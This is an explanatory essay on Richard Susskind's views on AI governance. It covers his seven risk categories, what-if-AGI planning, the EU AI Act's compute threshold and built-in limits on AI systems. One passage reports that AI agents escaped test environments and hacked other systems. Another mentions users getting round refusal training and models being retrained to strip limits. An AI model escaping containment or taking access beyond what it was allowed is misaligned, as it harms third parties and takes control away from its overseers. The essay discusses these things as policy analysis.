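# Richard Susskind's views on AI governance and regulation

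## Who Susskind is and why he wants AI governed

Richard Susskind is a British writer and adviser on law and technology who has worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1980s. For most of that time he wrote about what computers would do to lawyers and courts. More recently he has turned to what governments should do about AI. He gives his position most fully in *How to Think About AI*, a short book for general readers that Oxford University Press published in Britain in March 2025. Susskind calls balancing the benefits and threats of AI "the defining challenge of our age", and he wants states to prepare now, through national and international law, for systems far more capable than today's.

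### From legal software to AI policy

Susskind studied law at Glasgow and did a doctorate on AI and law at Balliol College, Oxford, in the mid-1980s. He turned the research into a book, *Expert Systems in Law* (1987). An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge of a subject and applies it to problems, so that general practitioners can handle questions outside their own field. The doctorate was partly philosophy, because anyone who builds such a program must make assumptions about what law is and how lawyers reason.

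In 1988 Susskind and another lawyer, Phillip Capper, published a program that took lawyers through the law on latent damage, including the case law on negligence and the recent legislation. Latent damage is damage that nobody notices when it happens, such as a fault in a building's foundations that appears years later, and the law on how long the owner then has to sue is complicated. According to the publisher's notice for Butterworths' *Latent Damage Law*, buyers got two floppy disks in a packet at the back of a hardback book, for £64.50. The biography in the OECD's *Richard Susskind* credits him with co-developing the world's first fully operational AI system for lawyers. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a later and more sceptical memoir of the field, includes the program among the projects that the public could actually use, but treats the overall approach as a failure.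 So Susskind had seen one wave of enthusiasm for AI in law collapse long before ChatGPT.

From 1998 to 2023 he was Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, and served six holders of the office. In the announcement of his departure, *Richard Susskind steps down as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice*, he recalled that judges had almost no basic technology when he started, not even email. According to *Richard's Latest Books*, the front page of his website, he has also been President of the Society for Computers and Law, a British body for technology lawyers, since March 2011, and he became a Commonwealth envoy on justice and AI in 2024. His training is in law and philosophy, not technology, as The JC's *Does the brave new world of AI utterly baffle you?* points out. He brings to AI policy long experience of how slowly public institutions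 adopt new technology.

Susskind divides the book into five parts, "Understanding AI", "Thinking Differently", "Making AI Work", "Confronting the Risks" and "Contemplating the Future". He makes his argument about governance in the fourth part, in chapter 8, "Categories of Risk", and chapter 9, "Harnessing AI", which together take up about forty of some 170 pages. These chapters rely heavily on a distinction he draws in chapter 3.

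### Process-thinking and outcome-thinking

In early 2023, former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the linguist Noam Chomsky, each with co-authors, published newspaper essays about ChatGPT within two weeks of each other. Kissinger announced an intellectual revolution, while Chomsky wrote of a false promise. Susskind thinks they disagreed so completely because they were looking at different things. He uses Chomsky as his example of process-thinking, which means judging AI by how it works inside, and Kissinger as his example of outcome-thinking, which means judging it by what it achieves and what effects it has. Publishers Weekly's review, *How to Think About AI* (2025), matches the names to the labels this way, but The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) mistakenly reverses them.

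Susskind regards the objection that a machine cannot be creative or exercise judgement as process-thinking. In an interview with the business writer Bernard Marr, *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (2025), he answered that most people who build AI want results as good as a person's or better, by whatever means suit a computer, and are not trying to copy the way humans work. He once told an audience of 2,000 neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons, and that surgeons are merely the best answer available for certain problems. In *Richard Susskind* (2025), a review of the book, the physicist Zhenwei Lyu highlights what Susskind calls the "AI Fallacy", the belief that AI must work like a human brain to do a task well.

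The distinction matters to governments because process-thinking can lead them to regulate the wrong thing. In his review of *How to Think About AI* for the Law Society Gazette, Michael Cross describes the danger as regulating today's technology when something else may be coming soon. An official who has learned that ChatGPT predicts the next word might write rules for systems that work that way, and would have to start again when engineers found a different method. Rules based on effects, such as lost jobs or wrong diagnoses, would still apply.

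Paul Morrison, in another review called *How to Think About AI*, quotes Susskind as saying that what the systems do "is of paramount concern, rather than how they do it". Lyu reads the book as more even-handed, with each way of thinking useful for some purposes, and that is surely the better position for regulation. Harm is an outcome, but an inspector has to look inside a system to learn why it caused harm or whether it will do so again. Susskind concedes, in another passage Morrison quotes, that there are no "general, systematic, scientific ways" of explaining how ChatGPT does what it does. That is a reason to watch outcomes closely for now and to fund research into how the systems work.

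The historian Janet Abbate makes a harsher complaint, that Susskind never asks readers to consider how AI might be designed differently, or who other than giant corporations might control it. John Naughton reproduces this passage of her review in *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (2026). Outcome-thinking invites this criticism, because someone who takes the machine as given and studies its effects can easily forget that people chose to build it that way. Susskind did, however, include corporate power among the dangers he described to Marr.

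### Seven categories of risk

In chapter 8, Susskind sorts those dangers into seven categories to make the subject manageable. The list is also useful to policymakers because the categories call for different kinds of government action. The definitions here follow the table in LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* (2025). The tasks for government are inferences from those definitions, separate from the remedies Susskind discusses in chapter 9.

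Existential risks threaten the survival of humanity or its long-term potential. Lyu's example is AI that becomes uncontrollable. A government could not protect its citizens from this by supervising domestic companies alone, since the system might come from abroad. It would also need agreements with other states and some power to stop a project before its builders finished. Catastrophic risks threaten disaster on a very large scale, but short of extinction. Publishers Weekly mentions the weaponization of AI by bad actors, and Susskind's notes to the chapter cite press coverage of AI and bioterrorism. Much of the protection against bioterrorism predates AI, such as control of dangerous materials and planning for epidemics. AI adds the need to check how much a publicly available system would help someone with bad intentions.

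Political risks concern democracy, surveillance and personal autonomy. A government may itself carry out the "relentless surveillance", a phrase Publishers Weekly takes from the book, so it would have to accept limits on itself and let courts enforce them. Private power is a separate problem. Susskind told Marr that the data, chips and processing capacity for AI are "in the hands of a very small number of non-state-based organizations", which he called a fundamental risk.

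Socio-economic risks include unemployment, inequality and bias. In her Spectator review *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age* (2025), Frances Gibb highlights driverless cars, which Susskind expects to have "colossal consequences" for a tenth of the labour force. A transport regulator could certify the cars as safe without helping the drivers. Helping them is a job for the ministries that handle tax, benefits and training. Susskind asks how people would earn a living if machines could do all their work, and how a state might redistribute the wealth that AI creates, but Gibb notes that he refrains from concrete answers.

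Unreliable performance means errors, including the invented facts that engineers call hallucinations (a word that, by Lyu's account, Susskind finds misleading). A government might respond by requiring tests before hospitals or courts adopt a system, and by setting rules on who pays when it goes wrong. Over-reliance means trusting a system too much, or losing the ability to manage without it. Susskind cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on one vast machine for everything and die when it breaks down. Making a system more reliable can worsen over-reliance, because users who see fewer mistakes stop checking it and forget how to do the work themselves. To prevent this, a health service or a court would have to keep trained people and manual procedures that seem wasteful while the system works.

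Lyu also mentions psychological risks, such as confusion about identity. Neither LLRX's table nor Morrison's list has a category for these, and the last category in both is inaction.

Susskind uses "inaction" to mean the harm that follows when people fail to develop or use AI that would have done good. In medicine, he expects AI to warn of illness early enough that many patients would never need surgery. He sees similar promise in law for people who cannot now get legal help. A government that took the risk of inaction seriously would use AI in its own services and identify rules that block useful systems without making anyone safer.

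Reducing the risks in the other six categories can increase the risk in this one. If a health ministry holds back a diagnostic program for another year of tests, it lowers the risk of unreliable performance, but the delay harms some patients whose illness the program would have caught. Officials tend to hear about harm from wrong diagnoses and not about harm from delay, because the victims of delay usually can't be identified. Putting inaction on the same list as the other risks means officials have to count both kinds of harm.

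How much weight to give the harm from delay is harder to judge, and it varies across the list. A country that adopts a medical tool late can still help later patients, but extinction is permanent, so the harm from delay is a much better argument against a slow approval process than against limits on a system that might escape control. The two demands can also apply to different systems. A government could bring tested diagnostic software into hospitals quickly and still be strict about the most powerful general systems.

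### Existential risk and a change of mind

According to Gibb, Susskind regards threats to humanity, whether from weaponised AI or from accidental destruction, as foreseeable or possible but unlikely. He still wants a "high state of alert". He writes that dismissing talk of existential risk or catastrophe is "either disingenuous or plain daft", and that those who feel relaxed about the risks have "not thought deeply enough".

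This is consistent, because even a small chance of losing everything can justify a good deal of precaution, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. The weakness of this reasoning is that even a remote possibility can seem to justify almost any measure if it is terrible enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the threat is credible, and for that Susskind relies mostly on the speed of progress. He told Marr that breakthroughs in AI came every five to ten years in the early decades and now come every six to twelve months, though he counts new uses and ideas as well as new technology.

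He also pointed to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which he said was doubling every six months. According to Marr's article, he concluded that twenty doublings in a decade would mean a billion-fold increase, but the correct factor is about a million. In an end note to the book, Susskind allows that the doubling time may be slowing to ten months, which would mean twelve doublings in a decade and a factor of about 4,000. Even a 4,000-fold increase is huge, and it supports his expectation that much more capable systems are coming. It is weaker evidence about whether those systems would be dangerous, which depends on what they can do and who controls them.

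Susskind came to this position late. He was an early and enthusiastic promoter of AI, and ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?* traces his second thoughts to the speed and direction of recent advances. Morrison reports his admission that he had once rather overlooked the risks, and quotes him as having "become more sharply aware of the range and scale of the threats". Susskind opens the book's chapter on risk by describing himself as "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared", and Polly Botsford, in her *Book review* for the website Legal Cheek, asks where "Reassuring Richard" has gone. Not every reader seems to have found him so gloomy, as Scottish Legal News ran the headline *Susskind cautiously optimistic on the impact of AI*. Both readings are partly right, because he has kept his old hopes for the technology and added the fears, and he describes the task as "saving humanity with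 and from AI".

In the book's conclusion, which LLRX quotes, Susskind guesses that people have "at least a decade" to decide what they want for humanity and to act on it through law, "if necessary, emphatically and pre-emptively". A decade from the book's publication ends in 2035. He also advises planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to arrive between 2030 and 2035, so by his own dates it could arrive before people have finished deciding.

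## Deciding what to regulate when AI changes faster than law

A legislature that starts work on an AI law has to guess what AI will look like when the law takes effect, often years later. Susskind thinks most lawmakers guess badly because they picture the systems they already know.

### The argument from speed

Susskind starts from the claim that the capabilities of AI systems are growing exponentially. His main evidence is the growth in the computing power used to train them.

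Next he argues that this growth has no apparent end. Mlčáková (2025), in *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, a review for a Czech law journal, lists this among five premises of the book, alongside the idea that technologies nobody has yet invented will shape the future. Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave in Oxford, makes the stronger claim that such technologies will affect people far more in the 2030s than today's tools do. Legislators can cope with rapid change when they know where it is heading, as they do when they set limits on car exhaust ten years ahead, but not when nobody knows what technology they will have to regulate.

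Susskind then says that policymakers concentrate on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. He calls the underlying habit "technological myopia", which Mlčáková explains as attending only to the current version of AI and its limits. There is some evidence that lawmakers do this. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a camp in policy debates that treats generative AI as a fundamentally new class of technology and wants entirely new laws and institutions for it.

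Susskind concludes that the resulting rules fit a technology that engineers are already replacing. For example, a law might require every chatbot to warn users that its answers may be false. That warning helps someone who reads an answer before acting on it, but it does little about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, which may send a payment before anyone reads anything.

The conclusion holds only for laws that define their target by its technical features. Fraud law, for example, applies to a lie told by letter, telephone or chatbot, and nobody had to rewrite it for each. Susskind is also warier of legislation than the argument from speed alone suggests. According to Mlčáková, he warns against a rush to regulate, loose use of the word "regulation", and rules that are too broad or too narrow. He proposes judging each risk by its likelihood, severity and time frame. The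 time frame affects which tools a government can use, because a new statute may arrive too late for a danger two years away, and officials would then have to rely on powers they already hold.

### What-if-AGI thinking

Susskind's remedy begins with six possible futures for AI. He described them in a talk in London, which the legal services company Axiom recounts in *The Legal Profession Isn't Ready for What's Coming* (2026). In the first, the "hype" hypothesis, the bubble bursts and people go back to their old ways of working. In the second, "Generative AI Plus", today's systems become reliable but then improve no further. The third is AGI, and the fourth is superintelligence, which would exceed human performance and build its own successors. The last two are a merger of people with machines and the replacement of humanity.

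Susskind doesn't claim to know which hypothesis will prove right, but he takes AGI most seriously for planning. What-if-AGI thinking means supposing that machines can already compete with people in every area, and working out what laws and services a country would then need. A finance ministry, for instance, would ask how to raise money if wages, and the income tax on them, shrank sharply, a question it might never face under the Generative AI Plus hypothesis.

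Susskind advises planning for AGI to arrive between 2030 and 2035. He told Marr that he is not certain it will come in those years, but that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for. In the book he goes further and calls AGI a probable future. Morrison quotes him saying that "failing to look squarely at AGI as a probable future would be unforgivable".

He told the lawyers at Axiom's event to run a short-term plan for efficiency alongside a separate project for the 2030s, since these are "different conversations" that belong "in different rooms". A government could divide its work the same way, because officials dealing with this year's chatbot complaints will rarely find time to plan the tax system of 2035.

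At the same event, in June 2026, Susskind said that governments and businesses were "sleepwalking" towards AGI. That is a little unfair to the British government, which published the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that month to help policymakers plan under uncertainty. But the office took until April 2025 to publish an earlier set of scenarios it had developed in 2023, and it labels the new document "not a statement of policy", so ministers have not committed to act on it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* asks the President of the European Commission for an AGI preparedness report with the authority of Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy. It says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

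Susskind has since applied the question to law, his own field. In *The Future of Law* (2026), the Society for Computers and Law announced his annual lecture for September 2026, titled "The Future of Law – Restated: What if AGI?"

### The half-out genie

The time for this planning is limited. Susskind says the genie is only half out of the bottle, and Gibb explains that he means computers are still within human control. He does not consider stopping AI altogether an option because, according to Mlčáková, he does not think people could do it.

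The Critic reports that the genie will stay half out of the bottle for only "about another decade", whereas in the book's conclusion Susskind speaks of "at least a decade". The difference matters to lawmakers because "at least" suggests that they can safely take ten years, while "about" suggests that they might have eight. Neither figure follows from the growth of compute, which can't be used to predict when control would be lost. Lawmakers also have much less time for some decisions than for others. For example, no government can recall every copy of a model once a developer has released it for anyone to download.

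### How the EU AI Act fared against the clock

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the argument from speed because the EU tried to regulate AI early. According to the Martens Centre (2024), a Brussels think tank, some lawmakers had learned from the disinformation panic of the late 2010s that they should regulate a technology before it grew beyond political control.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, with strict duties for uses such as marking exams or choosing whom to hire. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and a model that can write poems, code and medical advice has no single intended use. Parliament and the member states therefore added duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. They reached a political deal in December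 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for new general-purpose models applied from August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The following illustrative calculation, which is not Susskind's own, uses his figures on compute to estimate how far the technology moved in that time. If compute doubles every six months, it doubles about 8.7 times in 52 months, which is roughly a 400-fold increase. At the slower ten-month rate that his notes also mention, it doubles 5.2 times, which is about a 37-fold increase.

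| Period | Months | Growth if compute doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal (April 2021) to duties for general-purpose models (August 2025) | 52 | about 400-fold | about 37-fold |
| Proposal to the Commission's enforcement powers (August 2026) | 64 | about 1,600-fold | about 84-fold |
| Political deal (December 2023) to the duties | 20 | about 10-fold | 4-fold |
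| Political deal to the enforcement powers | 32 | about 40-fold | about 9-fold |

The first two rows make the Act look later than it was, because legislators wrote the rules for general-purpose models well after April 2021. The last two rows are fairer to the legislators, but a tenfold change between agreeing a rule and applying it is still more than most regulators ever face.

The older part of the Act is taking even longer. Its main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, more than six and a half years after the first draft, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

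### Why a compute threshold dates

In the notes to his book, Susskind cites Article 51(2) of the Act, which helps identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models are subject to extra duties. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Officials would find that hard to measure for every new model, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten million billion billion steps of arithmetic).

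A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not have the capabilities. If the classification stands, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow two ways of estimating the compute. One uses the design of the model:

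compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

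The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

When the negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, very few models had used that much computation in training. If the largest training run then used 10^25 operations, the largest three years later would use 64 times as much computation with a doubling every six months, or 12 times as much with a doubling every ten months. Regulators would then spend time on models that were above the threshold but no longer among the most advanced.

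The threshold can become outdated in the opposite way too, as capable systems fall below it. Engineers learn to get the same ability from less computation, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers. The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers, which can add a lot to what it can do. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models but leave out more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

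The AI Act partly allows for this. The threshold will become outdated, but the Commission can change it without a new statute, which would take much longer to pass. Parliament and the member states can object to the change. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments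 and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, because it exempts research (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, a better compute threshold in Article 51(2) would not have helped. The drafters would have been thinking of products on sale and missed harm that a system did before anyone sold it, which is the narrowness Susskind complains of.

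### The case for waiting

Other writers conclude from the same mismatch between law and technology that legislators should do less. Ian McDougall, a lawyer who heads the LexisNexis Rule of Law Foundation, objects to a "panicked rush to legislation". *Do we really need legislation on AI?* (New Law Journal, 2025) summarises his argument that existing law already covers most of the problems AI creates. He says new statutes aim either at something the law already deals with or at "truly self-aware AI", which may never exist.

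McDougall is probably right about many everyday harms. A hospital that injures a patient through careless use of software can already be sued for negligence. His second target, which Susskind would call process-thinking, is less convincing. A system doesn't have to be self-aware to take over a tenth of a country's jobs or help someone make a weapon, and existing law does little to address job losses on that scale.

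History strengthens the case for waiting. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that new technologies from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT have met with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the resulting special rules are brittle and protect established companies. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their mistakes become obstacles that outlast the technology.

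Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is an interesting opponent for Susskind because he expects more from AI than many supporters of regulation do. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent. He still opposes ambitious rules for now because, he argues, "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices shape later ones and become hard to undo.

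One of his examples is how future systems will learn on the job. They might keep a very long record of past work to consult, or they might change their own parameters as they go. A regulator could test the first kind of system once and rely on the result for some time, but the second kind would change slightly within days of passing. Someone writing a testing law today would have to guess which kind to write it for.

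Susskind's own premises support Ball's position here. If the most important technologies of the 2030s have not been invented yet, nobody can write detailed rules for them in 2026. The argument from speed shows that lawmakers will go wrong if they base statutes on today's systems, but it doesn't show that they will do better by trying to predict future ones.

Susskind's best reply is that the harm done while a government learns from experience depends on the risk. A country can let a bad hiring program operate for two years, study the damage and then legislate. It may not get that chance with an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes control. Waiting can also create path dependency, because companies build businesses and voters form habits around whatever the law has left alone. And planning commits a government to much less than legislating does. A ministry can work out what it would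 do about AGI, train staff and draft emergency powers without imposing duties on anyone.

Ball already accepts part of this. He supports action now where the threat is well defined, as in biosecurity, and he favours transparency requirements and whistleblower protection because they help in almost any future. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large models, but a year later he supported its successor, SB 53, after models that reason step by step had impressed him. His real disagreement with Susskind is therefore about how much detail anyone can get right in advance. Ball has the stronger case here, because what-if-AGI thinking is a good reason to prepare but a poor basis for technical rules about machines that do not exist.

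### Rules aimed at outcomes

A rule about effects might seem to avoid the difficulty, and Cross recommends "a dose of outcome-thinking" for regulators. For example, a statute could forbid developers to release any system that substantially helps an amateur make a biological weapon. It would apply to systems invented in 2034 as well as to today's chatbots.

Enforcement is the first problem, because someone has to decide how much help is substantial, who counts as an amateur and what test would settle this, and a developer needs to know all of it before release. Courts deal with vague standards such as "reasonable care" by deciding one case after another until lawyers can predict the result. That method has continued to work through many changes in technology, but it is slow and relies on a series of past accidents, so it suits wrong diagnoses much better than catastrophes.

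A legislature can combine the two kinds of rule by putting the outcome in the statute and leaving the measurement to regulations that officials can revise. Article 51 does roughly this. Its standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, while companies can calculate whether a model exceeds the 10^25 figure. This works only if the Commission keeps the figure up to date and has staff who can judge capabilities directly.

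Instead of compute, Ball would measure a company's spending on research and development. Companies track this spending carefully because it reduces their tax, and if anything they tend to overstate it. Inspectors would then supervise the company's conduct, as bank supervisors do, instead of approving one model at a time. This could cover dangerous tests inside a laboratory as well as finished products. But it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, and a spending threshold would also become outdated as the industry grows.

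### Susskind's dates and the forecasts of late 2026

When the book came out, its planning window was close to what a leading developer expected. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. His co-founder Shane Legg had long given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

Several forecasters have since moved their predictions earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent (*Shane Legg gives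 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026).

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. He saw about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI rapidly improves AI until it surpasses every human expert.

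Averaging these forecasts would be misleading because they measure different things, and a minimal AGI is an easier target than full automation. Still, they show that Susskind's window now falls between two serious bodies of opinion. His window is also a planning assumption, which can be useful even if the date turns out to be wrong. But a government that treated 2030 as the earliest date worth preparing for would be ignoring people who think AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2028.

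The Oxford researcher Toby Ord wants governments to prepare for AGI arriving either early or late. In another interview with Wiblin, he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half where spy planes could see them. Ord argues that such ideas come only after people have thought about a problem for a long time, which is a reason to start early even if AGI is far away.

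Legislation is harder to time. If the EU proposed a new law in December 2026 and took as long as it did with the general-purpose duties, the law would first apply in April 2031. That is early in Susskind's window and more than three years too late for Legg's forecast. It would be about nine years early for Erdil's median forecast, and officials would have to keep revising the law in the meantime.

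## Choosing among ethical principles, built-in limits and law

According to Mlčáková, Susskind asks people to decide what they want from AI and then find the most effective way to get it. In chapter 9 he considers four ways to act on a risk: published principles, limits built into AI systems, regulation, and changes to basic legal concepts.

Speeding shows how differently ethical principles, built-in limits and law work. In March 2025 Susskind discussed AI and justice on a panel with Lord Neuberger, a former President of the UK Supreme Court. The Commonwealth Secretariat (2025) reports that the panel imagined a time when people could not break the law, because a self-driving car, for instance, might remove the opportunity to speed. Suppose, in an example that is not Susskind's, that such a car is taking a badly bleeding passenger to a hospital six miles away. The journey takes twelve minutes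 at the legal limit of 30 miles an hour. At 45 it takes eight, but the car is more likely to kill someone on the way.

### Published principles

An ethical principle gives developers an aim, and they work out how to meet it. In his notes, Susskind calls the Asilomar AI Principles perhaps the best regarded. Researchers discussed them in 2017 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with large-scale risks, published them. One of the 23 principles is that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. Another is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

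There are now too many such lists. Susskind cites Juan David Gutiérrez's consultation paper for UNESCO (2024), which refers to an inventory of 167 sets of AI guidelines. UNESCO's own list has four values and ten principles. Susskind also cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who warns that the lists either repeat one another or conflict, and that companies can choose whichever one they like best.

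A single agreed list of ethical principles would not determine what the car should do. A duty to protect human life is a reason both to hurry to the hospital and to spare pedestrians, so someone at the car company would have to decide how to weigh the two. Susskind raised a similar worry with the Commonwealth audience about whose ethics and values a system should follow.

Principles also lack penalties. A law that contains only principles imposes no specific duties and has no consequences for those who ignore it, as Gutiérrez (2026) explains in *Governing AI*, the final version of the UNESCO paper. Principles do more when officials use them to interpret binding rules. The British government proposed this in 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply their current powers in light of five principles.

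### Limits built into the system

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code* that the design of software can control conduct as legal rules do. Susskind cites the book in chapter 9, but he had been using the idea, usually called code as law, for years. SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016), an account of a lecture he gave that year, describes his example of the card game Patience. A player who is stuck can cheat with a real pack by putting a red five on a red six, but a computer version doesn't allow the move. He expected such embedded rules to guide people through legal work from probate to complex derivatives.

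His own 1988 program was an early step in that direction. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he described it as a decision tree with more than two million paths, which reduced complex law to "a form of code". But it only gave advice, which a lawyer who disagreed could ignore.

Susskind cites his own Times column of 4 April 2024, "I Asked ChatGPT to Write Some Laws: This Is What Happened", in the same note as Lessig's book. Having a machine draft a law is much less drastic than having one enforce it. If a chatbot drafts a speed limit, a legislature still has to pass it, the police have to enforce it and a court may have to interpret it, whereas an engineer who builds the limit into a car does all three at once.

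The car would check its position against a map of speed limits, read road signs with a camera and never exceed the limit. This would prevent almost all speeding, including fatal speeding, without police. It would also treat every passenger alike, which police officers do not always do.

The bleeding passenger would lose several protections that a human driver has today. A police officer who stopped the driver could let them continue, or even escort them, and a prosecutor could drop the case. English courts recognise a narrow defence for people who break the law to avoid death or serious injury, and magistrates can find special reasons not to add penalty points. All of these protections depend on somebody being able to break the rule first. The passenger in the self-driving car could complain to the manufacturer afterwards, but the four minutes would already be lost.

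Mistakes would also spread further. If the map wrongly showed a limit of 20 on a fast road, every car would obey it until someone corrected the map. Nobody could break the limit, so no judge would ever rule on whether an emergency justified breaking it, and the engineer's reading of the law would stand by default.

Susskind partly answered this when he told the American Arbitration Association that judges are not transparent either, that they often give "ostensible reasons" for their decisions, and that people should not expect more of machines than of humans. This is a fair reply to the objection that a machine's reasoning is hidden, but a weaker reply to the passenger, who complains that nobody will consider the exception at all. Even a judge who gives poor reasons has to give them in public, where a higher court can reject them.

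Engineers can allow exceptions to built-in limits. Since July 2024 new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns speeding drivers or slows the car, but drivers can override it. A self-driving car could likewise accept an emergency request and drive somewhat faster. Some people would lie, so the car would report the journey and an official could later check whether the emergency was real. An override would be much harder to defend in a system that could help someone design an epidemic, because a later check could not undo the harm. Absolute limits therefore suit acts that are irreversible and hardly ever justified.

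Engineers cannot yet guarantee those limits in the most capable systems. In a computer game of Patience, a programmer writes out the rule and the computer applies it every time. Developers train a chatbot on examples to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the training. Filters on questions and answers help, though they miss some dangerous material and block some harmless material. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to remove the limits.

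According to Mlčáková, one of Susskind's main proposals is to build ethics, regulation and limits into AI systems. Since Susskind accepts that nobody can fully explain how ChatGPT works, he cannot assume that such limits will hold. A government that relied on them would have to keep testing them and have other defences in case they failed.

### Nine ways to regulate

According to The Critic, Susskind believes there is a moral duty to regulate how all users deploy AI. Mlčáková notes that Susskind covers the law itself in only about four pages, but the UNESCO paper he cites is more detailed. There, Gutiérrez describes nine approaches to regulation, from the lightest to the most coercive, and stresses that most laws combine several. The EU AI Act, for example, uses risk categories, technical standards and fines. Susskind does not rank the nine approaches, so the last column of this table is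 inferred from his other views.

| Approach | What lawmakers do | Fit with Susskind's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | State general aims | Lasts as technology changes, but is too weak for severe risks |
| Standards | Let companies show compliance by following technical standards | Easier to revise than a statute, but tied to known methods |
| Agile and experimental | Let companies test products under relaxed rules and supervision | Good for fast change, bad for dangers that one test could release |
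| Facilitating | Support research, skills and infrastructure | Reduces the risk of inaction |
| Adapting existing laws | Amend criminal, health or data law, for example | Quick, but keeps concepts he thinks out of date |
| Transparency | Make organisations disclose their use of AI | Works for notices, less well for explanations nobody can give |
| Risk-based | Impose stricter duties on more dangerous uses | Closest to his own method |
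| Rights-based | Give people rights whatever the level of risk | Concerns effects on people, so it can outlast a technology |
| Liability | Make those responsible pay compensation or penalties | Weak when the harm is too large to pay for |

The risk-based approach fits Susskind's views best because he also sorts dangers into categories and judges them by likelihood, severity and time frame. Access Now, a digital rights group that Gutiérrez quotes, objects that human rights are not negotiable and should not depend on a risk level. The two approaches can work together, since a law could give everyone the right to challenge an automated decision, as a Brazilian bill does, and still put the heaviest testing duties on the most dangerous systems.

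Standards are an example of how hard technical rules are to control. The draft UNESCO paper of 2024 counted nearly 300 standards relevant to AI, and Gutiérrez puts the figure at nearly 500 in the 2026 version. The draft described regulation through standards as handing some of the state's regulatory powers to standard-setting bodies. The final version describes standards more modestly, as a way to make mandatory rules precise. The change matters because engineers from the regulated companies often help write the standards.

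Experimental schemes seem to suit Susskind's belief that the technology will keep changing. In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax some rules and supervise a company while it tries out a product for a limited time. But the 2024 paper recommends such schemes mainly where risks are not high and human rights are not at stake, which rules them out for the systems that worry Susskind most.

Speeding is normally an offence by the driver, but the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car does not choose the speed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore gives that person immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator. The company can then correct a fault in every car at once, which fining a single driver could not do. However, the regulator has to know how the software behaves, and the company knows far more about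 that than anyone else.

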